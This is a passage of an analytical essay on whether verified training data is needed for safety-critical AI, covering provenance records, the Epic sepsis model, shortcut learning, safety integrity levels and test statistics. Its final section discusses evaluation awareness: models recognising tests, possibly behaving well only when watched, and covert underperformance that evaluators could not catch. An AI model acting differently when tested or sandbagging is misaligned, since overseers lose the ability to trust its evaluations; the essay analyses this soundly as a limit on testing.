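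A developer can instead start with sources it has reason to trust. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under an open licence. The compilers used the hand-checked records of the Data Provenance Initiative to choose its question-answering and similar datasets, keeping only those with an open licence, a recognised source and no model-generated text. Developers can therefore select text by origin even when there is far more of it than anyone could read. However, a known origin does not guarantee accuracy. A Victorian medical textbook has a known author and is in the public domain, but a model that learned doses from it could recommend a fatal one.

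Another option is to keep the old textbook but label it. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes adding information about source, date, subject and credibility to documents before pretraining a large language model. The model can then learn to treat a text from 1890 differently from a current one. The paper reports strong results on safety tests. But someone or something still has to judge each document's credibility, and checking those judgements across billions of documents is no easier than checking the documents themselves.

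### Records, inventories and proofs

A publisher can cryptographically sign a provenance record, which logs an item's origin and handling. Anyone can then confirm who signed the record and that neither the record nor the item has changed since. Common Crawl already makes part of this possible for web pages without signatures, because it keeps the address, capture time and a hash of each page it saves.

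Zhang and colleagues used its records to trace a document in FineWeb, another public training corpus, to the second a crawler fetched it. Although they could establish exactly where the document came from, it was nonsense from a site that traps crawlers in generated text. Part of it read "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". A signature would also have named someone willing to vouch for the document, but that would help only if developers refused text from signers they did not trust.

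The critics' second premise is therefore too strong if it applies to every property of verified data. A developer that keeps its crawl records can show which address each page came from and that nobody has altered the page since. But no one has shown how to establish that billions of pages are accurate or to rule out a few hundred planted ones. Without accuracy, the data would not meet the standard EASA sets for a runway camera.

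Supply-chain inventories work at the level of whole datasets and models. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares them to the batch records that let a food manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient and recall the right products. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for training datasets and their origin, licences and integrity. TAIBOM, a broader British project, aims to cover everything from training data to a system's results, but when the paper was written, it dealt only with a single neural network.

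A hospital with a good inventory could find out which of its products depended on a dataset known to be corrupted, but the inventory would not reveal the corruption itself. As Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues point out, inventory formats also assume that reliable information exists to put in them, and for most shared models nobody has declared the training data. A recall would also be harder than with food, because the developer may have to retrain the model, while a shop can throw away a bad jar.

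Some researchers work backwards from a model's answer. The method in *DataDignity* (2026) ranks the documents in a collection by how likely they are to support the answer, so that a person can inspect the best matches. If a chatbot gave a wrong dose, an investigator could use the method to look for a page with the same error. *DataDignity* cautions that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, not proof that the model learned the answer from it.

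Proving what a model was trained on would require evidence from the training itself. In one possible scheme, the developer publishes a hash of the dataset in advance and saves copies of the model during training. An auditor then picks stretches of the training at random, repeats them with the same data and checks that each one leads to the next saved copy. The necessary records exist for some open models. EleutherAI, a research group, published the code, intermediate copies and other training records for its Pythia models. Souly and colleagues used them to resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point. They were studying poisoning, but an auditor could begin in the same way.

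Such a proof would stop a supplier from showing a regulator one dataset and training on another. The regulator would still have to check whether the dataset was accurate, and the supplier would have to give an auditor access to data that most companies now keep private.

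## Whether checked data makes a system safe

The critics' first premise is that unchecked data can leave unknown hazards in a trained system. There is some evidence that systems built on checked data fail in similar ways, and some that unchecked data can make a system more dependable. Either finding would give the premise less weight.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, supplies a model that regularly recalculates each patient's sepsis risk. The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. It multiplies facts about the patient by fixed weights, adds the results and turns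 the total into a score. Epic developed and tested it on records from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The team ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since these could not have helped anyone.

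The area under the curve, or AUC, is the usual measure of how well such a model tells patients apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's own documents put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the outside team measured 0.63.

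At the hospital's chosen alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Most of the sepsis patients it detected got antibiotics in time anyway, but 183 were treated late.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert level, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that each hospital has to tune the model for its own staff. A higher level would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all alert levels. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. This is a better argument, but only if someone would have noticed those 183 alerts among nearly 7,000.

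In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the tool's shortfall in accuracy to its training labels. Epic had labelled cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and roughly when.

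A later study of 77,000 patients, reported in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports this explanation. On the same scale, the model scored 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It scored 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A blood culture is a test for infection, so the model became useful only after someone already suspected one.

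Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in parallel. The new version still performed well when the team counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. It still raises many false alarms. When the alert level was set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 74 to 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

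The result also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the second version's predictions for the same patients against three official definitions, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Someone checking the labels of a sepsis dataset would therefore have to choose a definition first, and that choice could change which labels they mark as errors.

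The Epic model is weaker evidence that good data gives no protection than people sometimes claim, because its dataset would have failed at least one of the five checks that make data verified. The records had a known origin and presumably nobody had tampered with them, but the labels were inaccurate for the purpose. A critic of web-scale data could fairly cite the case as support. The case does show that respectable records from real hospitals can fail those checks without anybody noticing until hundreds of hospitals have installed the product.

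### A shortcut learned from correct labels

A fairer test needs data with correct labels. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied scans that send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound they set off. They used images of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which reduces blood flow to the legs, and 142 healthy volunteers. The diagnoses came from clinical studies. Two scanners of the same model took the images.

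The researchers then selected training images so that the disease was more common on one scanner than on the other. In their main example, the correlation between disease and scanner had a magnitude of 0.5. If the two groups are equal in size, this corresponds to three-quarters of the patients on one scanner and three-quarters of the healthy volunteers on the other. A network trained on these images did well on test images with the same imbalance, but its performance fell steadily as the imbalance in the test images weakened or reversed. A second network, trained on balanced images, did about equally well on all the test sets.

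This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no connection with it. Here the shortcut was the scanner. Each machine left faint traces in the image from broken sensors and electrical noise, and a network could tell the two machines apart perfectly even after the team had corrected the faults it knew about. Recognising the disease was much harder (an AUC of about 0.77). When the researchers made scanner and diagnosis match completely, the network's answers depended only on which machine had taken the picture. Some bias was measurable even at a correlation of 0.25, or about 62 patients in every hundred on one machine instead of 50.

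Bender and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose, and the two scanners were slightly different versions of the model, which may have made them easier to tell apart. But hospitals produce similar imbalances unintentionally. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from ordinary practice, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they compared fracture patients with other patients who were similar in age, recent falls, scanner, urgency of the order and other factors, the AUC dropped to 0.52. The network had apparently been picking up signs of who gets an urgent X-ray and where. But another group's fracture detector kept an AUC of 0.99 in the same kind of test, although the researchers had fewer variables to match.

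The images behind the scanner problem all had the correct diagnosis, a known source and no alterations. The fault was in the mix of images, so it came under representativeness. But data is verified only against the conditions someone has listed, so the developers would have found the fault only if they had thought to compare diagnoses between two machines that were supposed to be identical.

Yet the records made the fault easy to find and repair. Because Bender and colleagues knew which scanner had taken each image, they could count patients per machine and drop images until the numbers balanced. Nobody can do the same for a few billion web pages. A model might learn a shortcut from a site's layout or its writers' dialect, and no table records either. So checked data lets people look for some of the reasons a system might be unsafe, but it does not make the system safe.

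### What broad web data can add

The developers of the runway camera had no photographs from winter. Web images would probably have included some wet tarmac and low sun, so a network trained on them first might have performed better on a January afternoon than one trained only on the developers' careful but incomplete collection.

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, made this idea popular. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. Earlier classifiers, most of them trained on a set of labelled photographs called ImageNet, did well on similar photographs but much worse on sketches or objects seen from odd angles. CLIP lost far less accuracy on these. The reason was not obvious, because CLIP differed from the older models in several ways at once.

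Fang and colleagues' *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the possible causes of the gain separately and traced it to the choice of training images. Replacing ImageNet with photographs from a photo-sharing site substantially changed how well the model performed on unfamiliar pictures. The amount of data, the use of captions and the mathematical objective did not explain the gain.

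Broad data collected from the web can help a model cope with distribution shift. The benefit comes from the choice of images, and nothing suggests that leaving them unchecked contributes to it, so a verified collection with the same variety ought to work as well. But a collection that varied would be too large for anyone to verify, so in practice a developer often has to choose between narrow, checked data and broad, unchecked data, or use one after the other.

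Robot makers mostly use both web data and recordings of robots at work. Their newer models start from a vision-language model, which has learned to relate images to text, and then learn movements from the recordings. *π0.5* (2025) describes one for household tasks, which its developers also retrained without the web data. The robot became significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from its own recordings, but its overall success at household tasks hardly changed. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the same experiments as evidence that recordings from other robots and other places mattered more than web data for work in unfamiliar homes. The experiment may understate the value of web data, though, because the retrained model still started from one that had learned from web images.

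*GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar gain with unseen objects. GR-3's developers selected image and text data from several sources, filtered it and rewrote some of the annotations. The result fits the view that varied data helps and that checking it does no harm.

The results in driving are harder to interpret. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) adapted a vision-language model using 94 hours of driving and fewer than 500 frames in which people had ranked possible manoeuvres. The resulting system won a Waymo competition on rare road situations. With so little driving data, the model's general knowledge probably helped, but the team compared different kinds of training on driving data and did not test the system without its earlier training on web data. According to *CLAP* (2026), driving systems built on language and vision-language models still perform substantially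 worse in rare situations, because those situations are scarce in the training data. If so, web data has not made up for the shortage that matters most for safety.

Experiments with harmful training text have had mixed results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small language models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abuse. Some exposure made it easier to steer the models away from toxic answers later, perhaps because they had formed a clearer internal representation of toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found a benefit from filtering. Models trained without text about dangerous biology resisted later attempts to teach them the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Both experiments tested unwelcome text rather than false text, and it is hard to see how an incorrect drug dose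 in the training data could help a medical model unless something marked it as wrong.

### Whether a good record is enough

If checked data can produce a bad system and unchecked data a good one, perhaps we should judge systems only by their results. This view has a respectable philosophical basis in reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. For example, a person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about optics.

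In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to scientific computer simulations, which can involve so many steps that no one can follow them. They argued that a scientist may still trust the results if the process behind them produces correct results most of the time. Evidence for this can include tests of the program, agreement between different models, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Counting right answers is therefore not enough. Their account also suits simulations better than language models, because a simulation usually starts from equations that physicists have tested separately, whereas a language model starts from its data.

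Alex John London makes a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. London concludes that hospitals should demand careful proof of a system's accuracy and worry less about whether its decisions can be explained.

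London's argument was about explanation, so applying it to the origin of data extends it. The extension has some appeal. Nobody asks whether the chemist who discovered a drug had read reliable books, because trials establish whether the drug works, though this may not hold for trials of medical AI. But a drug is licensed for a stated illness and dose, and human bodies are much alike, whereas a model that takes free text or camera images can receive inputs unlike anything in its trials. Its users may not realise when this happens.

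The main objection to relying on a record is that it supports predictions only while conditions stay the same. For the sepsis model, conditions differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that the same software did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Even after local retraining, the second version needed an alert level of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to catch the same share of cases, so an excellent record at the second would have been a poor reason to copy its settings at the first.

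Knowing what data a model was trained on helps people notice such changes before they harm patients. A hospital might use a scan-reading model successfully for three years and then buy another scanner. If its engineers have the training records and see that most of the scans of sick patients came from one machine, they will know to test the model again before using it with the new scanner. If they have only the three years of good results, they may not discover a problem until patients have been misdiagnosed.

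A reliabilist can answer that the hospital should keep a better record. It could log the conditions in which the model had been right, compare each new case with the log, and treat unfamiliar cases as untested. This would catch many changes without access to the training data. But it would miss changes in anything nobody had thought to log, such as which of two identical-looking scanners took the picture, and it would miss a planted backdoor until an attacker used it.

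Knowing the training data is not strictly necessary for trusting a system. A developer who doesn't know the data needs evidence from a wider range of conditions, and has less idea which conditions to try.

### People also learn from unchecked sources

Hospitals and licensing bodies check more of a surgeon's education than defenders of web-trained models imply when they compare the models with surgeons, whose reading no hospital audits. Medical schools choose what their students read, and in most countries a candidate must attend an approved school before she can get a licence. She then works under supervision for years. Her licence is therefore evidence of how she learned as well as how she performs, while passing the same examinations would only be evidence of how a model performs. A surgeon can also often remember where she learned something, and she trusts a journal more than a stranger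 on a forum. A language model trained in the ordinary way learns from both without any dependable record of which was which.

A doctor can lose her licence or be sued, which gives her a reason to admit when she is out of her depth. A model can't be penalised. Its makers can be, but responsibility may be split between the company that gathered the data, the one that adapted the model and the hospital that uses it, and each can blame the others. Legislators could remove much of this difficulty by making one of the three liable, which weakens the objection to unverified data. Whichever was liable would then presumably take a closer interest in the data.

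The biggest difference between a model and human doctors is that copies of a model share its mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1 per cent chance of holding some dangerous false belief. On average ten of them will hold it, and a patient of one of those ten who asks a second doctor will almost certainly get a better answer. Now suppose 1,000 clinics use one model, which has the same 1 per cent chance of having learned the same falsehood. The average is still ten clinics, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none is affected and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are, in which case a patient who goes to a second clinic will get the same wrong answer.

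Real products fall between the two. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model, but hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, so the copies are not identical. Other products may have more in common than buyers realise. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for finding shortcuts in medical imaging models, warns that a shortcut in one pretrained model can pass into many systems built on it, so two hospitals that bought from different suppliers might still have the same fault.

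Doctors share mistakes too. Whole generations have learned the same error from the same textbook, and correcting it can take decades. A software company can in principle correct every copy of a model as soon as it finds a fault, but customers may not install the correction. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model nearly three years after the company released its second.

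## How safe is safe enough, and how much testing would show it

The critics' third premise is that tests and operating experience cannot make up for unchecked data at the failure rates that safety requires. Whether that is true depends on the rate. An engineer may be able to show in an afternoon that a system fails less than once in a hundred attempts, but would have to run a single machine for longer than our species has existed to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

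### How engineers and regulators set the limits

Industrial plants express their limits as safety integrity levels, or SILs. Suppose a fuel tank would overflow and catch fire about once in ten years if nothing stopped the pump, and the company and its regulator will tolerate one such fire in 10,000 years. The automatic shut-off then has to cut the risk by a factor of 1,000, so it may fail on no more than one in every 1,000 occasions when it ought to act, which engineers call demands. In the table that Khlaaf and Myers West give, SIL 1 permits failure on at most one demand in ten, and each higher level divides the limit by ten, down to one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

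The whole calculation follows from the figure of 10,000 years, which no engineer can calculate.

The best-known limit in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided that allowance equally among them, so the limit applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The limit is looser for small aircraft. American guidance allows one catastrophic failure per million hours for the lightest single-engined aeroplanes.

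These figures started from risks people already lived with. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and civil nuclear power, tried to make that reasoning systematic. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he used accident statistics to estimate which risks Americans accepted in return for which benefits. He concluded that they would accept about a thousand times more risk from something they chose to do, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as a power station. Khlaaf and Myers West report that he later recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of one death per year for every 10,000 people, about the ordinary risk of daily life, and a design target 10,000 times lower.

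Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but they may have had no say in them. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues surveyed a group of Americans, who thought many existing risks were too high.

Starr also distinguished individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Patients of the 1,000 clinics that share one medical model face the same individual risk as patients of 1,000 doctors who make separate mistakes, but the shared model makes the societal risk much higher. Under a limit on individual risk alone, the two arrangements would count as equally safe.

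### Whether to compare the machine with a person

Nobody could have done the job of a reactor's safety system, so Starr had no reason to compare it with a human. But developers offer foundation models as substitutes for human labour, so some people want average human performance to be the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object partly because AI fails in different ways from humans, and partly because of who would set the limit. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators, informed by public attitudes, decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have taken over that decision and want public bodies to take it back.

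Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, made the best-known case for judging automated vehicles against human drivers in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled American road deaths under different rules for when to allow automated vehicles on the road. One rule allowed them once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and stricter rules waited until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, the early rule nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more, because people kept dying in ordinary cars during the wait and automated vehicles improved faster once they were on the road.

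The traditional limits give odd results for jobs that people now do badly. American traffic kills someone about once every two to three million hours of driving. If a regulator applied a limit of one death per billion hours to a whole car, it would have to ban a car that prevented 99 per cent of those deaths.

But the average driver is also a poor benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A car that is 10 per cent safer than the average may be more dangerous than the sober, attentive driver it replaces. It may also kill different people, and pedestrians have not chosen the risk as passengers have. Kalra and Groves's result also depends on the assumptions that somebody knows the car is 10 per cent safer and that early deaths would not turn the public against the technology.

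Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger case about who should decide than about what the decision should be. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles must either be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" or improve road safety overall. Parliament chose this human standard democratically, and it is more demanding than matching the average driver. It would work poorly for military targeting, the main concern of Khlaaf and Myers West, because nobody has comparable statistics on how often people make targeting mistakes.

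Aviation regulators are consulting the public more cautiously. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that EASA planned a survey for 2026 on how much control people would give AI in five situations, including automatic drone landings and airliners that taxi themselves. The answers will influence EASA's guidance but will not determine whether any particular system gets approval.

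### Credit for preventing accidents

Aviation regulators have traditionally asked what happens when equipment fails, and given it no credit for the accidents it prevents. EASA made an exception for light aircraft in its policy *Net Safety Benefit* (2021). Most European helicopter accidents involve small helicopters, and EASA thought that automatic stabilisation, or equipment that made pilots more aware of their surroundings, would have helped. But proving such equipment safe cost so much that few owners could afford to fit it.

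Under the policy, EASA may lower the equipment's development assurance level by one step, for example from B to C. The applicant then supplies less evidence about how it developed the equipment, but the permitted failure rate stays the same. The policy covers only single-engined aeroplanes and small helicopters. The equipment must address a safety problem that EASA has identified, and it must not let the aircraft do anything new, such as fly by instruments when it was previously limited to visual flying. A board decides each case, because EASA regards the assessments as "somewhat subjective". EASA will not accept level D for equipment whose failure would be catastrophic.

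EASA's draft AI guidance of June 2026 would extend the idea to AI, according to mefby. A system shown to make operations safer could have its level lowered by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. A board would again decide. mefby does not give the floor or list the eligible aircraft. How much the credit matters would depend on both, and on what happens to EASA's initial bar on machine learning at levels A and B. If EASA kept the bar but applied it after the credit, a function whose failure would be hazardous could move from B to C and become eligible.

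In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA said that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". This type of credit is consistent with that, because the failure limit stays the same. But with less evidence, EASA would be less certain that the system met the limit.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that a system has a fixed but unknown probability *p* of failing on any one trial, and that the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gave the chance of missing bad documents in a random sample. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, engineers usually set that chance at 5 per cent:

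(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with the same confidence, that the probability is below a given limit.

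| Limit | Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | about 30 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | about 300 demands |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |
| Catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours |

One machine running day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete the testing in the last row. All the world's airliners together fly well under 100 million hours a year, so they would need more than thirty years.

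One failure in *n* trials raises the 95 per cent limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so SIL 3 would take about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Engineers would normally also want to fix the fault, and the changed system would then start with no failure-free trials.

Testing to the industrial levels is practical. A simulator can run 3,000 trials quickly, and 30,000 is feasible if software can mark the results. If a specialist spends five minutes on each answer, 30,000 trials would take 2,500 hours, which is well over a year of one person's work, but a company could still afford it. So the critics' third premise does not hold at every failure rate. For most industrial limits, testing could in principle make up for unchecked data, as long as the trials are independent and representative.

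### Attempts to get round the billion hours

In 1993, two pairs of researchers examined whether engineers could establish extremely low failure rates without such long tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, addressed rates below one failure in ten million hours.

Tests would hardly ever reveal the faults that determine whether a program reaches one failure in a billion hours, because those faults show up about that rarely. This weakens one possible shortcut, which is to record how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its faults and then project the trend forward.

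Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that someone would have to show that the failures are independent, and that measuring how often all three fail together takes as long as testing a single program to the same limit. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already reported evidence against independence in 1986. They ran a million tests on each of 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. Language models from different companies have learned from many of the same web pages, so they probably share mistakes too.

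Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, started from the tester's beliefs. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they asked how confident someone should be after a long clean run. Suppose the tester begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

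T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether formal proofs, a good development process or experience with similar products could provide the missing confidence. They concluded that none of these, alone or together, could justify enough of it, and advised engineers to design systems that do not depend on claims that software is this reliable.

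Nobody tested airliner software for three billion hours, yet airliners have an excellent safety record. Regulators assign the software a development assurance level and check that its developers did the work that level requires. They do not ask for a failure rate for the software itself. It would be unfair to require a statistical proof for a neural network when nobody has ever supplied one for a conventional program.

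But conventional software has a documented trail from requirements to code. At the highest levels of safety, trust rests almost entirely on evidence of how people made the system, and that evidence is weakest for a model trained on web-scale data. The 1993 results of Butler and Finelli and of Littlewood and Strigini therefore support the critics, although both papers were about ordinary programs.

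### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation assumes that the assessor knows nothing about the system before testing, which is rarely true. She may have reviewed the design or seen a similar product in service. Bayesian statistics is the standard way to combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires her to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can give probabilities that reflect what they really believe, and the result may depend on failure rates she has never thought about.

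Conservative Bayesian methods require much less. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states one or two beliefs she can defend, and the method otherwise makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose she has confidence *c* that the failure probability is no higher than some very low value *a*, and wants to show that it is no higher than a limit *b*. In the worst case, the true value is exactly *a* if she is right and just above *b* if she is wrong. After *n* clean trials, her confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

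c(1 − a)^n / [c(1 − a)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n]

For SIL 4, *b* is one in 10,000. If her review has left her 90 per cent confident that the true figure is no worse than one in 100,000, she needs about 8,300 clean trials to be 95 per cent confident that the system meets SIL 4. If she starts only 50 per cent confident, she needs about 32,700 trials, slightly more than the rule of three requires, and if she starts 10 per cent confident, she needs about 57,100.

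These starting points are invented, but comparing them suggests how much testing verified data could avoid. An assessor who had good records of the training data, and knew that it covered the conditions of use, might reasonably choose a much higher starting point than one who knew only that the data came from the web. In this example, the lower starting point requires nearly 50,000 more trials, which would be inconvenient but possible.

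An assessor may already be 90 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in ten billion hours. Even then, she would need some 830 million hours of testing without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours. Any test that a company could afford would barely raise her confidence.

### Whether the assumptions hold for a foundation model

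Real trials are never perfectly independent or representative, but engineers can come close when they know what a system will face. They know this for the shut-off on the fuel tank, but not for a model that accepts free text. Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with aircraft approval. Regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its use, and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, general puzzles and exam questions do not test a model for any particular job, even if it scores highly on them.

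Even well-chosen trials can leave a group of patients almost untested. An assistant that recommends drug doses might answer 30,000 realistic test questions without a dangerous error. If one question in a thousand concerned an infant on dialysis, the test included only 30 such questions. By the rule of three, the overall failure rate is below one in 10,000, but the rate for these infants could be as high as 10 per cent.

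It is also easy to produce test questions that aren't independent. If the testers wrote 300 cases and had software rephrase each one a hundred ways, they would have 30,000 questions, but the model would probably get all the versions of a case right or all of them wrong. The evidence would then be worth about as much as 300 trials, which is enough for SIL 2.

Frequent model updates shorten the time available for testing. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and risks, on 3 September, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later. A hospital could collect 30,000 trials in that time by running 400 a day, but collecting three billion hours would require about 1.7 million copies of the model running without a break. A hospital can keep using the old version for as long as the supplier offers it, and EASA expects aircraft makers to do the same.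 If the hospital accepts the update, it has to argue that results from the old model still apply to the new one.

Models may also have met the test questions during training. If a model had memorised half of the 30,000 questions, its correct answers to those would show nothing about new patients, and the remaining 15,000 would support a limit of only one in 5,000. Testers usually do not know how many questions a model has memorised. Researchers at Scale AI measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did almost as well as on the public test.

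### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and clean up their exhaust only during those tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate, but they didn't reflect the cars' emissions on the road. A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

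Test recognition is already common. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised the company's existing tests 99.72 per cent of the time. Recognising a test does not mean behaving differently in it, and there is no evidence that GPT-5.2 hid dangerous errors. In the worst case, however, a model would behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test. At that rate of recognition, only 84 of 30,000 trials would then provide any evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper limit an engineer could claim for its failure rate would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 28.

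OpenAI presented a test of the later GPT-6 Astra as evidence of good conduct. The test set difficult hacking problems that a model could also score on by cheating. Astra never tried to cheat, while another OpenAI model, Sol, tried to most of the time. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its attempts. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming and defines it broadly, as reasoning about any feedback or oversight outside the scenario itself. A model can therefore metagame without concluding that the situation is fake.

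Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that because Astra so often recognised tests, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", in remarks quoted by Transformer, a publication on AI. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that if the model secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had.

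Most of this evidence concerns misconduct, such as cheating or deceiving users, rather than honest mistakes, such as misreading a dose. A model might also make fewer honest mistakes during a test if it recognised the test and worked more carefully. The risk is smaller for a component like the runway camera, because a network that receives only images has little to distinguish a test from normal use if the test images come from real flights.

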